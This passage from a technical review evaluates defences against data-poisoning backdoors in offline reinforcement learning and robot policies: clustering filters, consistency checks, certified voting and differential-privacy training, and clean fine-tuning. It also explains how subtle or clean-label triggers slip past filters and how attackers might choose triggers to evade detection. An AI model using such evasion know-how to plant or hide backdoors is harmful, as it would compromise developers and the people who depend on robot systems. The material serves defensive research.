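The left-hand side is the squared distance between the average activations of the two groups, σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group in any direction, and ε is the share of poisoned records. The guarantee requires a larger distance when the attacker poisons fewer records: the averages must be at least 7.7σ apart if 10% of the records are poisoned, and at least 24.5σ apart if 1% are. The method can still succeed at smaller distances, but this is not guaranteed.

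The developer must also supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned records. Tran and colleagues removed 1.5 times that many records from each class. In their main experiments on small photographs, the filter usually removed all or nearly all of the poison. In the worst case, 57 of 250 poisoned images remained, but the trigger's success rate on test images still fell from 74% to 2% after retraining. So a filter doesn't have to find every poisoned record, as long as those it misses are too few to plant the backdoor.

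### Results on the BAFFLE datasets

Gong and colleagues ran both filters on policies from all nine algorithms, with 10% of each dataset poisoned. A filter that flagged records at random would have a precision of about 10%. The table shows the precision of activation clustering.

| Algorithm | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Walker2D | Carla-Lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWAC | 9.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
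| Behavioural cloning | 8.2% | 5.8% | 10.0% | 52.3% |
| BCQ | 4.4% | 10.8% | 9.3% | 0.0% |
| BEAR | 14.7% | 10.0% | 9.0% | 0.0% |
| CQL | 18.6% | 0.0% | 98.7% | 100.0% |
| IQL | 17.0% | 10.0% | 36.0% | 89.3% |
| PLAS-P | 17.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.7% |
| SAC-off | 18.8% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 8.1% |
| TD3+BC | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.5% | 92.0% |
| Published average | 10.4% | 5.1% | 18.7% | 39.4% |

The published average for Hopper seems to be wrong, since the nine figures above it average 12.0%. With either average, the filter did about as well as guessing on Hopper and worse than guessing on Half-Cheetah.

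Detection scores varied widely between algorithms, which the averages don't show. On the driving task, activation clustering had a perfect F1 score of 1.0 for CQL, 0.94 for IQL, 0.92 for TD3+BC, and 0 for AWAC, BCQ and BEAR. The nine policies learned from the same poisoned images, so the difference must come from how each algorithm represents them. The method wasn't dependable across tasks for any algorithm. With CQL, it gave excellent results on Walker2D and Carla-Lane but found nothing on Half-Cheetah.

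Spectral signatures did no better on the robots, with average precisions of 9.3%, 6.9% and 19.0% on Hopper, Half-Cheetah and Walker2D. These results also depended on information a real developer would lack, because Gong and colleagues set the number of records to remove at 1.2 times the true number of poisoned ones.

Some individual figures don't fit the described set-up. If the spectral filter removes at most 1.2 times as many records as were poisoned, its recall can't be more than 1.2 times its precision. Yet for CQL on Walker2D, the paper reports 24.5% precision and 62.0% recall. The activation clustering figures for BEAR on Half-Cheetah imply that the filter flagged about half the data, although the rule allows only clusters under 35%. The overall finding that both filters often do no better than chance on robot data is probably sound because it rests on many results, but the individual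 figures are less certain.

Gong and colleagues suggest that the filters did better on the driving task because a white patch differs so much from the pixels around it. Another advantage of images is that a person can look at what the filter flagged. Chen and colleagues recommend averaging the images in each cluster, and in the driving data the average should show the white patch in the corner. A developer could train several policies, inspect the cluster that each one produces, and delete the records in the one that appears to contain the trigger before training the final policy with any algorithm. For robot readings, the developer could instead compare the distribution of each reading inside and outside the cluster. Gong and colleagues did not test either way of inspecting clusters.

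### When removing records raises the poisoning rate

A filter also deletes clean records, and if it deletes too many, the remaining data are more heavily poisoned than before. Let p be the poisoning rate, R the recall and P the precision. The filter flags a share pR/P of all records, so the poisoning rate after removal is

p′ = p(1 − R) / (1 − pR/P)

This is lower than p only if P is greater than p, which means the filter has to flag poisoned records at a higher rate than random selection would. In the table above, only 12 of the 36 combinations clearly meet this condition.

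On Half-Cheetah, activation clustering had an average precision of 5.1% and an average recall of 12.5%. In a dataset of one million records, 10% of them poisoned, a filter with those figures would catch 12,500 of the 100,000 poisoned records and wrongly flag about 233,000 clean ones.

| | Before filtering | Flagged and removed | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| All records | 1,000,000 | 245,000 | 755,000 |
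| Poisoned records | 100,000 | 12,500 | 87,500 |
| Share poisoned | 10% | 5.1% | 11.6% |

The developer loses a quarter of the honest data and ends up with a higher poisoning rate. This example is only illustrative, because it combines averages over nine algorithms that don't describe any single run. With the published figures for CQL on Walker2D (98.7% precision and 70.0% recall), the rate would drop from 10% to 3.2%. That may still be too high, since Kalra and colleagues planted a working backdoor by marking 2.31% of a driving dataset.

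An attacker can also exploit a filter. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) describes an attack on world models, networks that predict the result of an action. Plots of the poisoned records showed no obvious outliers. Applying TRIM, a filter that repeatedly fits a model and drops the records that fit worst, made the attack more damaging. The researchers conjecture that the poisoned records caused TRIM to remove clean ones. This attack has no trigger either, but it shows that filtering can do harm in practice as well as in calculations.

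The poisoning rate may not always be the right measure. Experiments on language models suggest that the number of poisoned examples needed to implant a backdoor stays nearly constant as the dataset grows. *!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026), which poisoned 1% of the data for an open-source robot policy, does not settle whether this also holds for robot datasets. If it does, deleting any poisoned records helps a little, but the filter in the example would still leave seven-eighths of the poison in place.

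### Why filters built for classifiers struggle with policies

Activation clustering and spectral signatures were designed for data with class labels, and both process one class at a time. Chen and colleagues offer a reason this works. In one of their attacks, images of stop signs with a sticker were labelled as speed limit signs. These poisoned images stand out from the others labelled "speed limit" because the network still has to tell ordinary stop signs from speed limit signs. It doesn't need to learn the differences among genuine speed limit signs, so those stay close together.

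A robot's actions are continuous, so there are no classes to cluster separately, and Gong and colleagues clustered all the records together. The largest difference among a walking policy's activations may then be between left and right steps, or between walking and stumbling, and k-means will split the data there whether or not any of it is poisoned. A developer could divide the actions into groups and filter each group, but the boundaries would be arbitrary.

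Unlike a set of mislabelled stop signs, the BAFFLE poisoned records also don't share one target output, because the failing policy chooses a different bad action in each state. A spectral filter depends on poisoned records differing from clean ones in a common direction, and the varied actions probably weaken that shift.

A trigger made of ordinary values makes poisoned records even harder to find. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that even with images, the activations of poisoned and clean examples don't separate well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single changed pixel. A trigger of three median velocities is likely to be at least as subtle in a policy's seventeen-number input.

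### A trigger that only a joint test could reveal

Zhao and colleagues' trigger raises a single reading to its 95th percentile, so that it no longer matches the readings it normally follows. Tests that check each value separately miss it because the value is still within the observed range. They write that the trigger bypasses anomaly detection filters, but they didn't run any filter and report only returns with and without the trigger.

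A joint test might well catch it. The figures below come from an invented example in which two velocities are each normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.95, and the attacker sets one of them to its 95th percentile in 5% of the records. The developer predicts that velocity from the other and flags every record where the prediction is off by more than three standard deviations of the usual error.

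| Correlation between the two readings | Poisoned records flagged | Honest records flagged | Precision | Poisoning rate after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 78% | 0.3% | 94% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.3% | 36% | 4.9% |

The test removes most of the poison when the correlation is strong but hardly any when it is weak, so an attacker could try to hide by choosing a weakly correlated reading. Zhao and colleagues chose a strongly correlated one because the broken correlation is the signal that the policy learns. A weaker signal would be harder to detect, but it should also be harder to learn and more likely to be confused with normal states.

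Real robot data would make the test less accurate than this. Walking produces curved and repeating patterns that a single correlation describes badly, and a stumble can create rare combinations without any attacker. The developer also has to estimate the correlations from the poisoned data, which makes them look weaker than they are. Zhao and colleagues also poison the records whose value a trained value network predicts worst, and these may be unusual to begin with. Choosing these records makes the attack much stronger. With the trigger on every tenth step of Walker2D, the return dropped to 452, compared with 2,972 when they chose the same number of records at random. A test that compares poisoned records with equally unusual clean ones would be harder to pass, but nobody seems to have built one for this attack.

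### Poison with correct actions

In both of these attacks, the poisoned records contain bad actions. But the attack by Kalra and colleagues on a car-racing policy puts its red square only on frames in which the demonstrator actually pressed the gas, a method called clean-label poisoning. A filter for actions unsuited to the situation will find nothing, and behavioural cloning uses no rewards that could look suspicious.

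A developer could apply activation clustering to this policy by treating each of its five actions as a class label, but Chen and colleagues' explanation for the method's success doesn't apply here. A stop sign mislabelled as a speed limit sign stands out because it came from another class, whereas a marked "gas" frame came from the "gas" class. The slower check, in which a new network classifies the removed records, would probably fail too. The new network would correctly label most of the frames "gas", and the developer would conclude that they were not poisoned.

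The red square might still affect the activations enough to form a separate cluster, as the white patch did for some algorithms in the BAFFLE driving data. Kalra and colleagues didn't test any detection methods, and they name detection as future work.

The red square is easy to find because identical pixels recur in the same corner of many frames. Kalra and colleagues also tried less visible marks. A fixed patch of random noise made the policy press the gas 80% of the time, compared with 96% for the red square. In a separate comparison, they brightened a small patch by a fixed amount, which worked 88% of the time. The brightened patch's colour depends on the original pixels and so varies from frame to frame, which means a search for repeated pixels would miss it. To gain nearly complete control with these subtler marks, they had to alter 20% to 25% of the gas frames, or roughly a tenth of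 the dataset. A filter would then have more altered frames to find, but checking the policy's ordinary reward would reveal little. With the red square, that reward stayed roughly stable until 70% to 80% of the gas frames carried the mark.

### Changing the data instead of deleting records

A developer can also alter all the data slightly, hoping to destroy the trigger without finding it. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested this on simulated driving policies in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*. Their trigger is a manoeuvre by other vehicles, such as two cars overtaking the victim on both sides at once. It makes the poisoned policy either brake suddenly or turn left. They poisoned 10% of the data and added an equal number of harmless trajectories that resemble the trigger, so that the policy would react only to the exact manoeuvre.

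The two defences tested were trajectory smoothing, which evens out the recorded movements before training, and DP-SGD, which changes the training itself. DP-SGD limits the size of unusually large gradients (the signals that adjust the network's weights) and adds random noise to them, so that no small group of records should have much influence. The table shows the share of triggered episodes in which the car failed to reach its destination, on maps of three difficulty levels.

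| Attacker's chosen action | No defence | Trajectory smoothing | DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden braking | 100% | 21% to 31% | 100% |
| Left turn | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Smoothing was quite effective against the braking backdoor, considering that a clean policy failed in up to 23% of ordinary episodes. On the easy map, it raised the return with the trigger present from 35 to 319, compared with 388 for a clean policy without the trigger. It achieved very little against the left-turn backdoor, raising the return on the same map from 7 to 67. The researchers suggest that a turn needs both speed and steering and that smoothing doesn't disrupt this combination enough. The two backdoors used the same trigger and differed only in the harmful action, so a developer who doesn't know which action the attacker chose can't rely on smoothing.

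DP-SGD failed in every case. The poisoned records apparently didn't produce unusually large gradients, so it had little to limit. It is also poorly suited to an attacker who controls a tenth of the data, since many small contributions in the same direction add up. Other training methods assume an explicit limit on how many trajectories the attacker controls.

### Do the records fit together?

If each record in a trajectory stores its next state, that state should equal the state in the following record. A developer can check whether the two match, since an attacker who changes one may forget to change the other. This check would catch Zhao and colleagues' attack, which writes the trigger into the state of one record but leaves the preceding record unchanged. In an unpoisoned simulator log the two states should match exactly, so the check could find nearly all the poison with hardly any false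 alarms. If the records are out of order, the developer can look up whether each state also appears as the next state of some other record, as every state except the first in an episode should.

An attacker can easily defeat the check by also writing the trigger into the preceding record. The check is impossible if the dataset stores each state only once and the training software takes the next state from the following record. Gong and colleagues describe each of their records as a state, an action and a reward, so the BAFFLE data may lack the second copy of each state that the check needs.

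A developer who has the simulator can also place the simulated robot in the recorded state, apply the recorded action and compare the result with the next recorded state. Both BAFFLE and Zhao and colleagues' attack replace the action but keep the next state that followed the original one, so this replay should expose them. The developer can recompute the reward in the same way. A developer without a simulator could train a network to predict the next state and flag the records it predicts badly, though that network would learn from suspect data. On a real machine, sensor noise would hide small mismatches, which Zhao and colleagues' attack may produce because it keeps the harmful actions close to the original ones.

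Neither team tested any of these checks on its own poisoned data, and apparently no one has published a test of them against a backdoor in an offline dataset. This is surprising because the checks are simple and both attacks look vulnerable to them.

Consistency checks would not catch an attacker who carries out the bad behaviour and records it. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) used this approach on a vision-language-action model, a large robot policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into actions. The researchers replaced 5 of 500 demonstrations with ones that contained the trigger and the attacker's chosen behaviour. They carried out each replacement in the simulator and confirmed by replay that its actions could be reproduced. Every state in these demonstrations follows from the one before, so there is no inconsistency to detect.

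Comparing whole trajectories is more promising in this case, because the poison is concentrated in five complete demonstrations instead of spread over all of them. The five came from different tasks, so someone who watched all the demonstrations of one task might notice that a single one ended differently. A person could watch all 500 short recordings, but larger collections would need an automatic comparison. *!Imperio, smolVLA* lists dataset auditing and anomaly detection on trajectories as future work.

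### What a published hash can establish

Gong and colleagues suggested that publishers release a hash with each dataset, but didn't test this. There is arguably little to test, because cryptographers already understand well how hashes detect changes to a file. However, an attacker who can replace the dataset on a website may also be able to replace the hash on the same page, so the developer should get the hash through a separate channel, such as a published paper. A harmless conversion to another file format also changes the hash, and developers who see many false alarms may stop checking.

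*dataRLsec* (Pandian and Kshetri, 2026) proposes combining hash verification with behavioural cloning that weights records differently. The weighting would have to deal with any poison added before the publisher computed the hash.

If the publisher of a dataset with many contributors kept a separate, signed hash for each upload, a developer who found one poisoned trajectory could trace it to its contributor. The developer could then remove everything else that contributor had uploaded, including records that no filter had flagged.

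## Can training limit what a few poisoned trajectories can do?

A certified defence leaves poisoned records in the training data but comes with a proof that they can't change the outcome by more than a stated amount. Unlike a filter, it doesn't have to find them. The proof holds for any trigger or harmful action, so it also covers poison that filters tend to miss, such as records with correct actions. It holds only if the amount of data the attacker altered is within an assumed limit.

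### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *COPA*, published the first practical defence of this kind for offline reinforcement learning. Their method has four steps:

1. Split the trajectories into separate parts, for example 50.
2. Train one policy, called a subpolicy, on each part.
3. In each state, let the subpolicies vote, and take the action with the most votes.
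4. Work out from the margin how many trajectories an attacker would have to change to alter the result.

A hash assigns each trajectory to a part. For video games, the method adds up all the pixel values in the trajectory, divides by the number of parts and uses the remainder to choose the part. The assignment depends only on the trajectory itself, so adding or removing one trajectory affects only one of the 50 subpolicies and can change only one vote, however harmful the trajectory is.

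Suppose that in some state 34 subpolicies vote to brake, 11 to accelerate and 5 to turn. Each subpolicy that the attacker turns from braking to accelerating reduces the margin by two. After 11 such changes the vote is 23 to 22, and the car still brakes. After 12 it is 22 to 23, and the car accelerates. The braking action therefore has a certificate of 11 changes. The general formula is

K = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

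Here n₁ is the number of votes for the winning action and n₂ is the number for the runner-up. The brackets mean rounding down, and t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 if it would lose one. The tie rule doesn't affect the certificate for a 34-to-11 vote. For a 34-to-12 vote, 11 changes would produce a tie at 23, so the certificate is 11 if the runner-up would lose the tie and 10 if it would win.

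Replacing a trajectory can do more harm than adding one. The new trajectory has a different hash and may go to a different part, so one subpolicy can lose a good trajectory while another gains a bad one. Wu and colleagues therefore count a replacement as two changes, and the 34-to-11 vote is safe against only five replaced trajectories.

The tests used two video games, Breakout and Freeway, in which the player crosses a busy road, and a simulated motorway called Highway. With 50 subpolicies and DQN, a standard value-learning algorithm, the average certificate was 16.8 changes in Freeway, 7.2 in Highway and 2.1 in Breakout. The maximum, from a unanimous vote, would be 25. Moving forward is nearly always right in Freeway, so the subpolicies mostly agree. In Breakout the paddle often has to change direction, and a wrong move as the ball arrives can lose the round.

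Splitting the data can also lower scores, because each subpolicy learns from only a fiftieth of it. The average score fell from 12.0 with one policy trained on all the data to 11.0 with the vote in Freeway, and from 98 to 60 in Breakout, where scores varied widely. The vote made no real difference in Highway. Adding up the votes over the last four states enlarged the certificates slightly in Freeway, but reduced the score to 15 in Breakout and halved it in Highway.

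### From one action to the whole return

A certificate for a single state doesn't limit the loss of return, because once an attacker has flipped one action, the episode may continue through states nobody has checked. Wu and colleagues therefore search possible episodes. They start with the episode that the unattacked policy produces and raise the number of changes until some action along the way could flip. They then follow both branches to the end, and repeat. In the braking example, accelerating becomes possible at 12 changes and turning at 15. The lowest return on any branch is the guaranteed minimum for a given number of changes.

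The number of branches grows exponentially with episode length, so the search covered only 400 steps of Freeway and 75 of Breakout. The search also requires a fixed starting state, an environment without chance events and a finite list of actions. The last condition rules out the walking robots, whose actions are continuous.

### Limiting each record's influence with noise

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, removed these restrictions by using differential privacy. Researchers developed this property to protect people whose data go into a published statistic or model. A randomised training algorithm M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible results,

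P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

When ε and δ are small, adding or removing any one record barely changes the probability of any result. An observer therefore can't tell from the trained policy whether a particular person's record was in the data, and an attacker can't achieve much with one poisoned record. The protection weakens as the attacker adds more records, because the privacy loss for a group of k records grows in proportion to k (Razmi, Lou and Xiong, 2023, *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*).

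Training achieves this property in the same way as DP-SGD, the method that failed against the driving backdoors. DP-SGD shortens any gradient longer than a limit C, so a poisoned record can push the weights by at most C. It then adds noise, scaled as a multiple of C, which hides a push of that size. To protect whole trajectories, Liu and colleagues train a copy of the policy on each sampled trajectory, limit the total change in each copy's weights, average the changes and add noise to the average.

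The limit on probabilities leads to a limit on return:

J(π_poisoned) ≥ e^(−ε) · (J(π_clean) − bδ)

Here b is the highest possible return, and ε and δ now refer to all the altered trajectories together. If δ is negligible, guaranteeing half the return requires an ε of at most ln 2, or about 0.69. Dividing that evenly among 70 altered trajectories leaves about 0.01 for each, which is very strict. Liu and colleagues got much larger certificates by using Rényi differential privacy, which adds up the privacy loss more tightly. For DQN on Freeway with medium noise, it raised the average per-action certificate from 0.7 to 58.7 trajectories.

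Both returns in the formula are averages over the random noise in training, so one unlucky training run could fall below the guaranteed value.

The noise also makes the policy worse when there is no attack. The table shows average returns without poison or trigger. C51 is a variant of DQN that learns the whole distribution of returns instead of their average.

| Task | Algorithm | No noise | Low noise | Medium noise | High noise |
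|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | DQN | 20.1 | 16.9 | 16.6 | 16.0 |
| Freeway | C51 | 21.3 | 16.1 | 15.3 | 15.1 |
| Breakout | DQN | 385.4 | 366.6 | 320.8 | 268.4 |
| Breakout | C51 | 389.3 | 369.0 | 270.4 | 102.7 |
| Half-Cheetah | IQL | 96.5 | 90.5 | 87.0 | 83.4 |

### How large is the improvement?

Liu and colleagues report that performance in Freeway drops by no more than 50% with up to 7% of the training data poisoned. For COPA, the limit is 0.008% of the data. In Breakout, the limits are 2.05% and 0.0075%. The 50% is relative to the return of a policy trained with noise, which is already lower than that of ordinary training. With high noise in Freeway, half of that return is 8.0, or 40% of what ordinary training achieves.

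The percentages make the improvement look larger than it is. The Freeway dataset of Liu and colleagues had 976 trajectories, so 7.17% is 70 trajectories. COPA's 0.008% would be less than a tenth of one trajectory in that dataset, so the figure appears to come from COPA's original dataset of 121,892 trajectories, where it is about 10. The improvement is therefore about sevenfold in number of trajectories, rather than the 900-fold that the percentages suggest. The same calculation for Breakout gives about 75 trajectories against 16.

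The gain for single actions also depends on the game. At similar clean scores, the average certificate rose from 10.1 to 58.7 trajectories in Freeway but only from 6.6 to 7.6 in Breakout. The new method still applies more widely, because it handles full-length games, chance events and continuous actions.

The results on Half-Cheetah are better than the headline figure. With medium noise and 2,000 trajectories, the guaranteed minimum return was 48.8 with 10% of the trajectories altered and 23.2 with 20% altered, which is 44% and 73% below the unattacked policy's 87.0. Liu and colleagues did not test a backdoor, but they ran two other attacks on this task, one that replaced rewards with random numbers and one that reversed their sign. With 10% of the trajectories altered, the more damaging attack left a return of 68.5, well above the guaranteed minimum.

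### Does the guarantee hold when the trigger appears?

The voting certificate applies to any state, including one that contains a trigger. Wu and colleagues state it for a clean dataset that an attacker then alters, but the argument also works in reverse. If K changes would restore a developer's suspect dataset to the clean one, and the vote in some state withstands K changes, then training on the clean dataset would have produced the same action there. A developer can therefore compute useful certificates without clean data.

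Such a certificate guarantees that the policy responds to the trigger as a clean-trained policy would. A clean-trained policy might still react badly to a strange observation, though clean policies lost little performance in the BAFFLE tests.

A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't check the triggered state in advance, and certificates for ordinary states don't apply to it. The developer could instead compute the margin at every step while the policy is in use and treat a narrow vote as a warning. This takes more computing power, since all 50 networks must run at each step. With COPA's most elaborate voting rule, a Freeway episode took 79 seconds instead of 2.5.

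A wide margin is reassuring only if the attacker poisoned no more than the number of trajectories the certificate covers. The BAFFLE attack poisons nearly every full-length trajectory. If a developer applied COPA to a task with discrete actions and similar poison, all 50 subpolicies would train on poisoned data. They could then vote unanimously for the harmful action, which would give it the highest possible certificate.

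Return certificates are less useful against backdoors, at least as published. Wu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues compute them for a clean test environment, where no attacker shows the trigger and a backdoored policy is meant to do well anyway.

The theorem of Liu and colleagues does, however, seem to allow a stronger conclusion than they draw. It rests on a property of differential privacy called post-processing: anything one calculates from the trained policy inherits the same guarantee. The return in episodes where the attacker shows the trigger is also something one could calculate from the policy, so the same inequality should hold for it:

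triggered return (poisoned) ≥ e^(−ε) · (triggered return (clean) − bδ)

The inequality holds for every trigger, including one the developer has never seen. To get a number from it, the developer has to assume how much return a clean-trained policy would lose when the trigger appears. If that loss were 3.3%, as in the BAFFLE tests, a 50% certificate would guarantee that the poisoned policy keeps about 48% of the normal return while the trigger appears. Nobody seems to have tested this on a backdoor, and a policy trained with noise might react to a trigger differently from the policies in the BAFFLE tests.

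### Certified amounts and published attacks

The 7% and 10% in the certificates are percentages of trajectories, while the 5% and 10% in the attacks published by Gong and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues are percentages of single transitions, so the figures can't be compared directly.

Liu and colleagues also certify robustness to changes in individual transitions. They found that, for the same guaranteed return, an attacker may alter only about ten times as many transitions as trajectories in their datasets, which contain 2 million transitions each.

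| Case | Share of trajectories | Share of transitions |
|---|---|---|
| COPA, largest certificate for one action in Freeway | 0.02% | – |
| Liu and colleagues, half the return in Freeway | 7.2% | about 0.035% |
| Liu and colleagues, 56% of the return in Half-Cheetah | 10% | about 0.1% |
| Attack by Zhao and colleagues | not reported | 5% |
| BAFFLE attack | nearly 100% | 10% |

The published attacks thus alter roughly 50 to 300 times as many transitions as the certificates cover. The proofs don't rule out that attacks of this size would succeed against noisy training, but the gap doesn't show that they would.

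Certificates are better suited to an attacker who contributes a few complete trajectories to a large collection. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, for example, replaced 5 of 500 robot demonstrations, which counts as ten changes (five removals and five additions). A vote of 36 to 14 among 50 subpolicies would withstand that many. But each subpolicy would learn from only ten demonstrations, and the developer would have to train a large robot model 50 times.

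Splitting the data into more parts raises the maximum certificate but leaves each subpolicy with less data. To certify an action against changes to 10% of the trajectories, a developer would need at least one part for every five trajectories, even with a unanimous vote. If the attacker replaced trajectories instead of adding them, each part could contain only two or three trajectories. Hardly any policy could learn a difficult task from so little data.

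*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) suggests a way to use fewer parts. It examines how easily an attacker can change each network's vote, instead of assuming that one bad example is always enough. With robust networks, a few parts gave stronger guarantees than many. But the method covers only classifiers and attackers who change labels, and an attacker who plants a trigger usually changes the inputs too. Researchers have begun to design certificates specifically for backdoors, as in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) and *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026).

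In practice, both approaches can protect against more poison than the proofs cover. Razmi and colleagues put a trigger on half the images of one class and found that splitting the data among several networks and taking a noisy vote was an effective defense. They credit the splitting as well as the noise. Adding more noise in DP-SGD also weakened the backdoor, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary images.

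*Amulet* (2025) tested this protection on a language model with three billion parameters. With ε set to 1, DP-SGD reduced the attack success rate by 95 percentage points when the data contained 67 poisoned records, but gave no protection when it contained 3,367. Even for 67 records, the formal guarantee is too loose to be useful, because it allows a probability to change by a factor of e⁶⁷, or about 10²⁹.

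## Does further training on clean data remove the backdoor?

A developer who has trained a policy on suspect data may also have a smaller set of records from a trusted source. Training the policy further on those records, known as clean fine-tuning, is a repair that takes little compute and requires no knowledge of the trigger. Many developers fine-tune anyway, to adapt a policy to their own robot or task. In most published tests, clean fine-tuning weakened the backdoor only a little, but in some it removed most of it.

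### Why clean records may leave a backdoor alone

A very simple policy shows the difficulty. It computes one torque, a, from the robot's readings:

a = w·x + v·z

Here x is the list of ordinary readings and w holds their weights. The trigger feature z is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and v is the weight that the poisoned records have given it. For a clean record with the correct torque a*, a common training loss is L = ½(a − a*)². Its gradient with respect to v is

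∂L/∂v = (a − a*) · z

If z is 0 in every clean record, the gradient with respect to v is zero, no matter how large the error is or how many records the developer uses. Training can change every weight in w, but v stays the same, so the trigger shifts the torque by as much as before.

Many training programs also apply weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero. In its decoupled form, each step multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.0001, 50,000 steps shrink v by about 0.15%. Halving v would take about 23 million steps. Even if λ were a hundred times larger, 50,000 steps would remove only 14% of v.

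An older form of weight decay adds a penalty on large weights to the loss itself. Adam, the most common training algorithm for neural networks, divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size, so a weight whose only gradient comes from this penalty moves by nearly the full learning rate at every step, even though the penalty is tiny. A trigger weight of 1 would shrink almost to zero within a few thousand steps. A developer could easily try this, but it should work only on weights that the clean data don't use at all. For other weights, the gradients from the data are much larger than the penalty's.

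### When the trigger overlaps with ordinary data

Clean training can correct v if the trigger feature sometimes occurs in clean records. Suppose it appears in a fraction q of them, always with the correct action, and the rest of the policy is already right. The average gradient on v is then q·v, so after N steps of plain gradient descent, about e^(−ηqN) of v remains. The table uses the same learning rate as before and ignores weight decay.

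| Clean records that contain the trigger feature | Trigger weight left after 50,000 steps | Trigger weight left after 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | almost 0% |
| 1% | 86% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 98.5% | 86% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

Raising the learning rate tenfold has the same effect as training ten times as long. Both help when the trigger feature is rare in the clean data, but not when it is absent. Adam would probably correct a rare feature faster than the table shows, because it enlarges small gradients, but it can't enlarge a gradient of zero.

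The BAFFLE trigger lies between these cases. Each of its three median velocities is common in clean data, so the policy has to recognise the combination. If the three readings were independent, and "near the median" meant the middle tenth of each reading's values, one clean record in a thousand would have all three near their medians. A real robot's velocities are correlated, so the true share could be quite different, but is unlikely to be zero.

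In a deep network, no single weight represents the trigger, but some neurons may respond only to it. If such a neuron outputs zero on all clean data, as the widely used ReLU neurons can, its incoming and outgoing weights get no gradient, just like v. *ATAAT* (2026), a study of attacks on vision-language-action models, makes the same argument about weights that the clean task hardly uses.

Other neurons respond both to the trigger and to ordinary observations. Clean training changes their weights, which also changes how the policy responds to the trigger. This can weaken or strengthen the backdoor, because the clean loss doesn't measure what the policy does when the trigger is present.

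Offline reinforcement learning has the same problem in its value network, which has learned to assign a high value to the harmful action in triggered states. Clean records update the estimates for clean states, so they don't directly correct that value. CQL's conservative penalty doesn't help much either, because it applies only in states from the dataset, and a clean dataset contains no triggered states.

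### Fine-tuning the BAFFLE policies

Gong and colleagues tested clean fine-tuning on all nine of their algorithms. Their attack had replaced 10% of each dataset with poisoned records, so they used the displaced originals as clean data. The policies had not been trained on these records, which numbered about 100,000 for Walker2D. Fine-tuning lasted 50,000 epochs, a tenth of the original training, with the other settings unchanged. Each "epoch" was probably a single update, because 50,000 full passes over the data would take far longer than usual. The researchers then tested the policies with the trigger present on one step in every twenty.

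| Task | Loss from the trigger before fine-tuning | Change in triggered performance | Approximate loss after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 39.2% | +3.4% | 37.1% |
| Half-Cheetah | 23.4% | +8.1% | 17.2% |
| Walker2D | 29.9% | −0.9% | 30.5% |
| Carla-Lane | 17.2% | +1.2% | 16.2% |

The last column is an estimate that treats the published changes as relative and assumes that fine-tuning did not alter performance without the trigger. By this estimate, fine-tuning restored about a quarter of the performance lost to the trigger in Half-Cheetah and less than a tenth in Hopper and Carla-Lane. In Walker2D, performance with the trigger got slightly worse.

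The clean data were unusually well suited to removing the backdoor. Each record was the original version of a poisoned one, so in the robot tasks it showed the right action in a state only three readings away from the triggered one. A real developer's trusted data would rarely match the poison so closely. The training was also long. Assuming batches of 256, a common size, 50,000 updates would use each Walker2D record about 128 times.

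The test doesn't show that clean fine-tuning must fail. Gong and colleagues kept the original learning rate and didn't try longer training or a larger clean set. They also measured the result only with isolated triggered steps, although twenty triggered steps in a row had done much more damage to the same policies. Fine-tuning might have changed that damage by a different amount.

A developer with 100,000 trusted records could also train a new policy on them alone. The new policy would not contain the backdoor, though it might walk less well than one trained on all one million records. The suspect policy is worth repairing only if it performs clearly better than this replacement.

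### Longer training in two-player games

An older experiment gives some idea of what longer training can do. In *BACKDOORL*, Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) planted backdoors in policies for simulated two-player contests such as sumo wrestling, using behavioural cloning on recorded games in which the player lost on purpose after seeing the trigger. The opponent triggered the backdoor by standing still for a short time. The policies had memory, so they could keep losing after the opponent started moving again.

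The researchers then generated 1,000 normal games and trained each policy on them for 200 epochs. The table shows how often the policy won, out of 1,000 test games in each condition.

| Game | Wins without the trigger, before fine-tuning | Wins with the trigger, before | Wins with the trigger, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (four-legged players) | 49.9% | 23.8% | 39.0% |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 47.1% | 9.9% | 5.0% |
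| You Shall Not Pass | 49.9% | 17.0% | 23.8% |
| Sumo | 28.1% | 10.9% | 22.5% |

Fine-tuning closed more than half of the gap in two games and about a fifth of it in You Shall Not Pass. In the humanoid version of Run to Goal, the policy won less often after fine-tuning, and the researchers suspect overfitting. Some of the gains may come from better play in general, because the policy kept learning from a winning player.

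Another 500 epochs changed the results by only about one percentage point. Wang, Javed and colleagues suggest that more training improves the winning behaviour but can't fully remove the losing behaviour, because the trigger action seldom occurs in normal games. If they are right, training for longer in the BAFFLE test might not have helped much either.

### Robot policies that learn from demonstrations

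Fine-tuning matters even more for vision-language-action models, because users normally download a large model and adapt it with their own demonstrations. Three studies have measured whether backdoors survive this step. In all three, the attacker controlled part of the training as well as the data, so the results don't carry over directly to an attacker who only publishes data.

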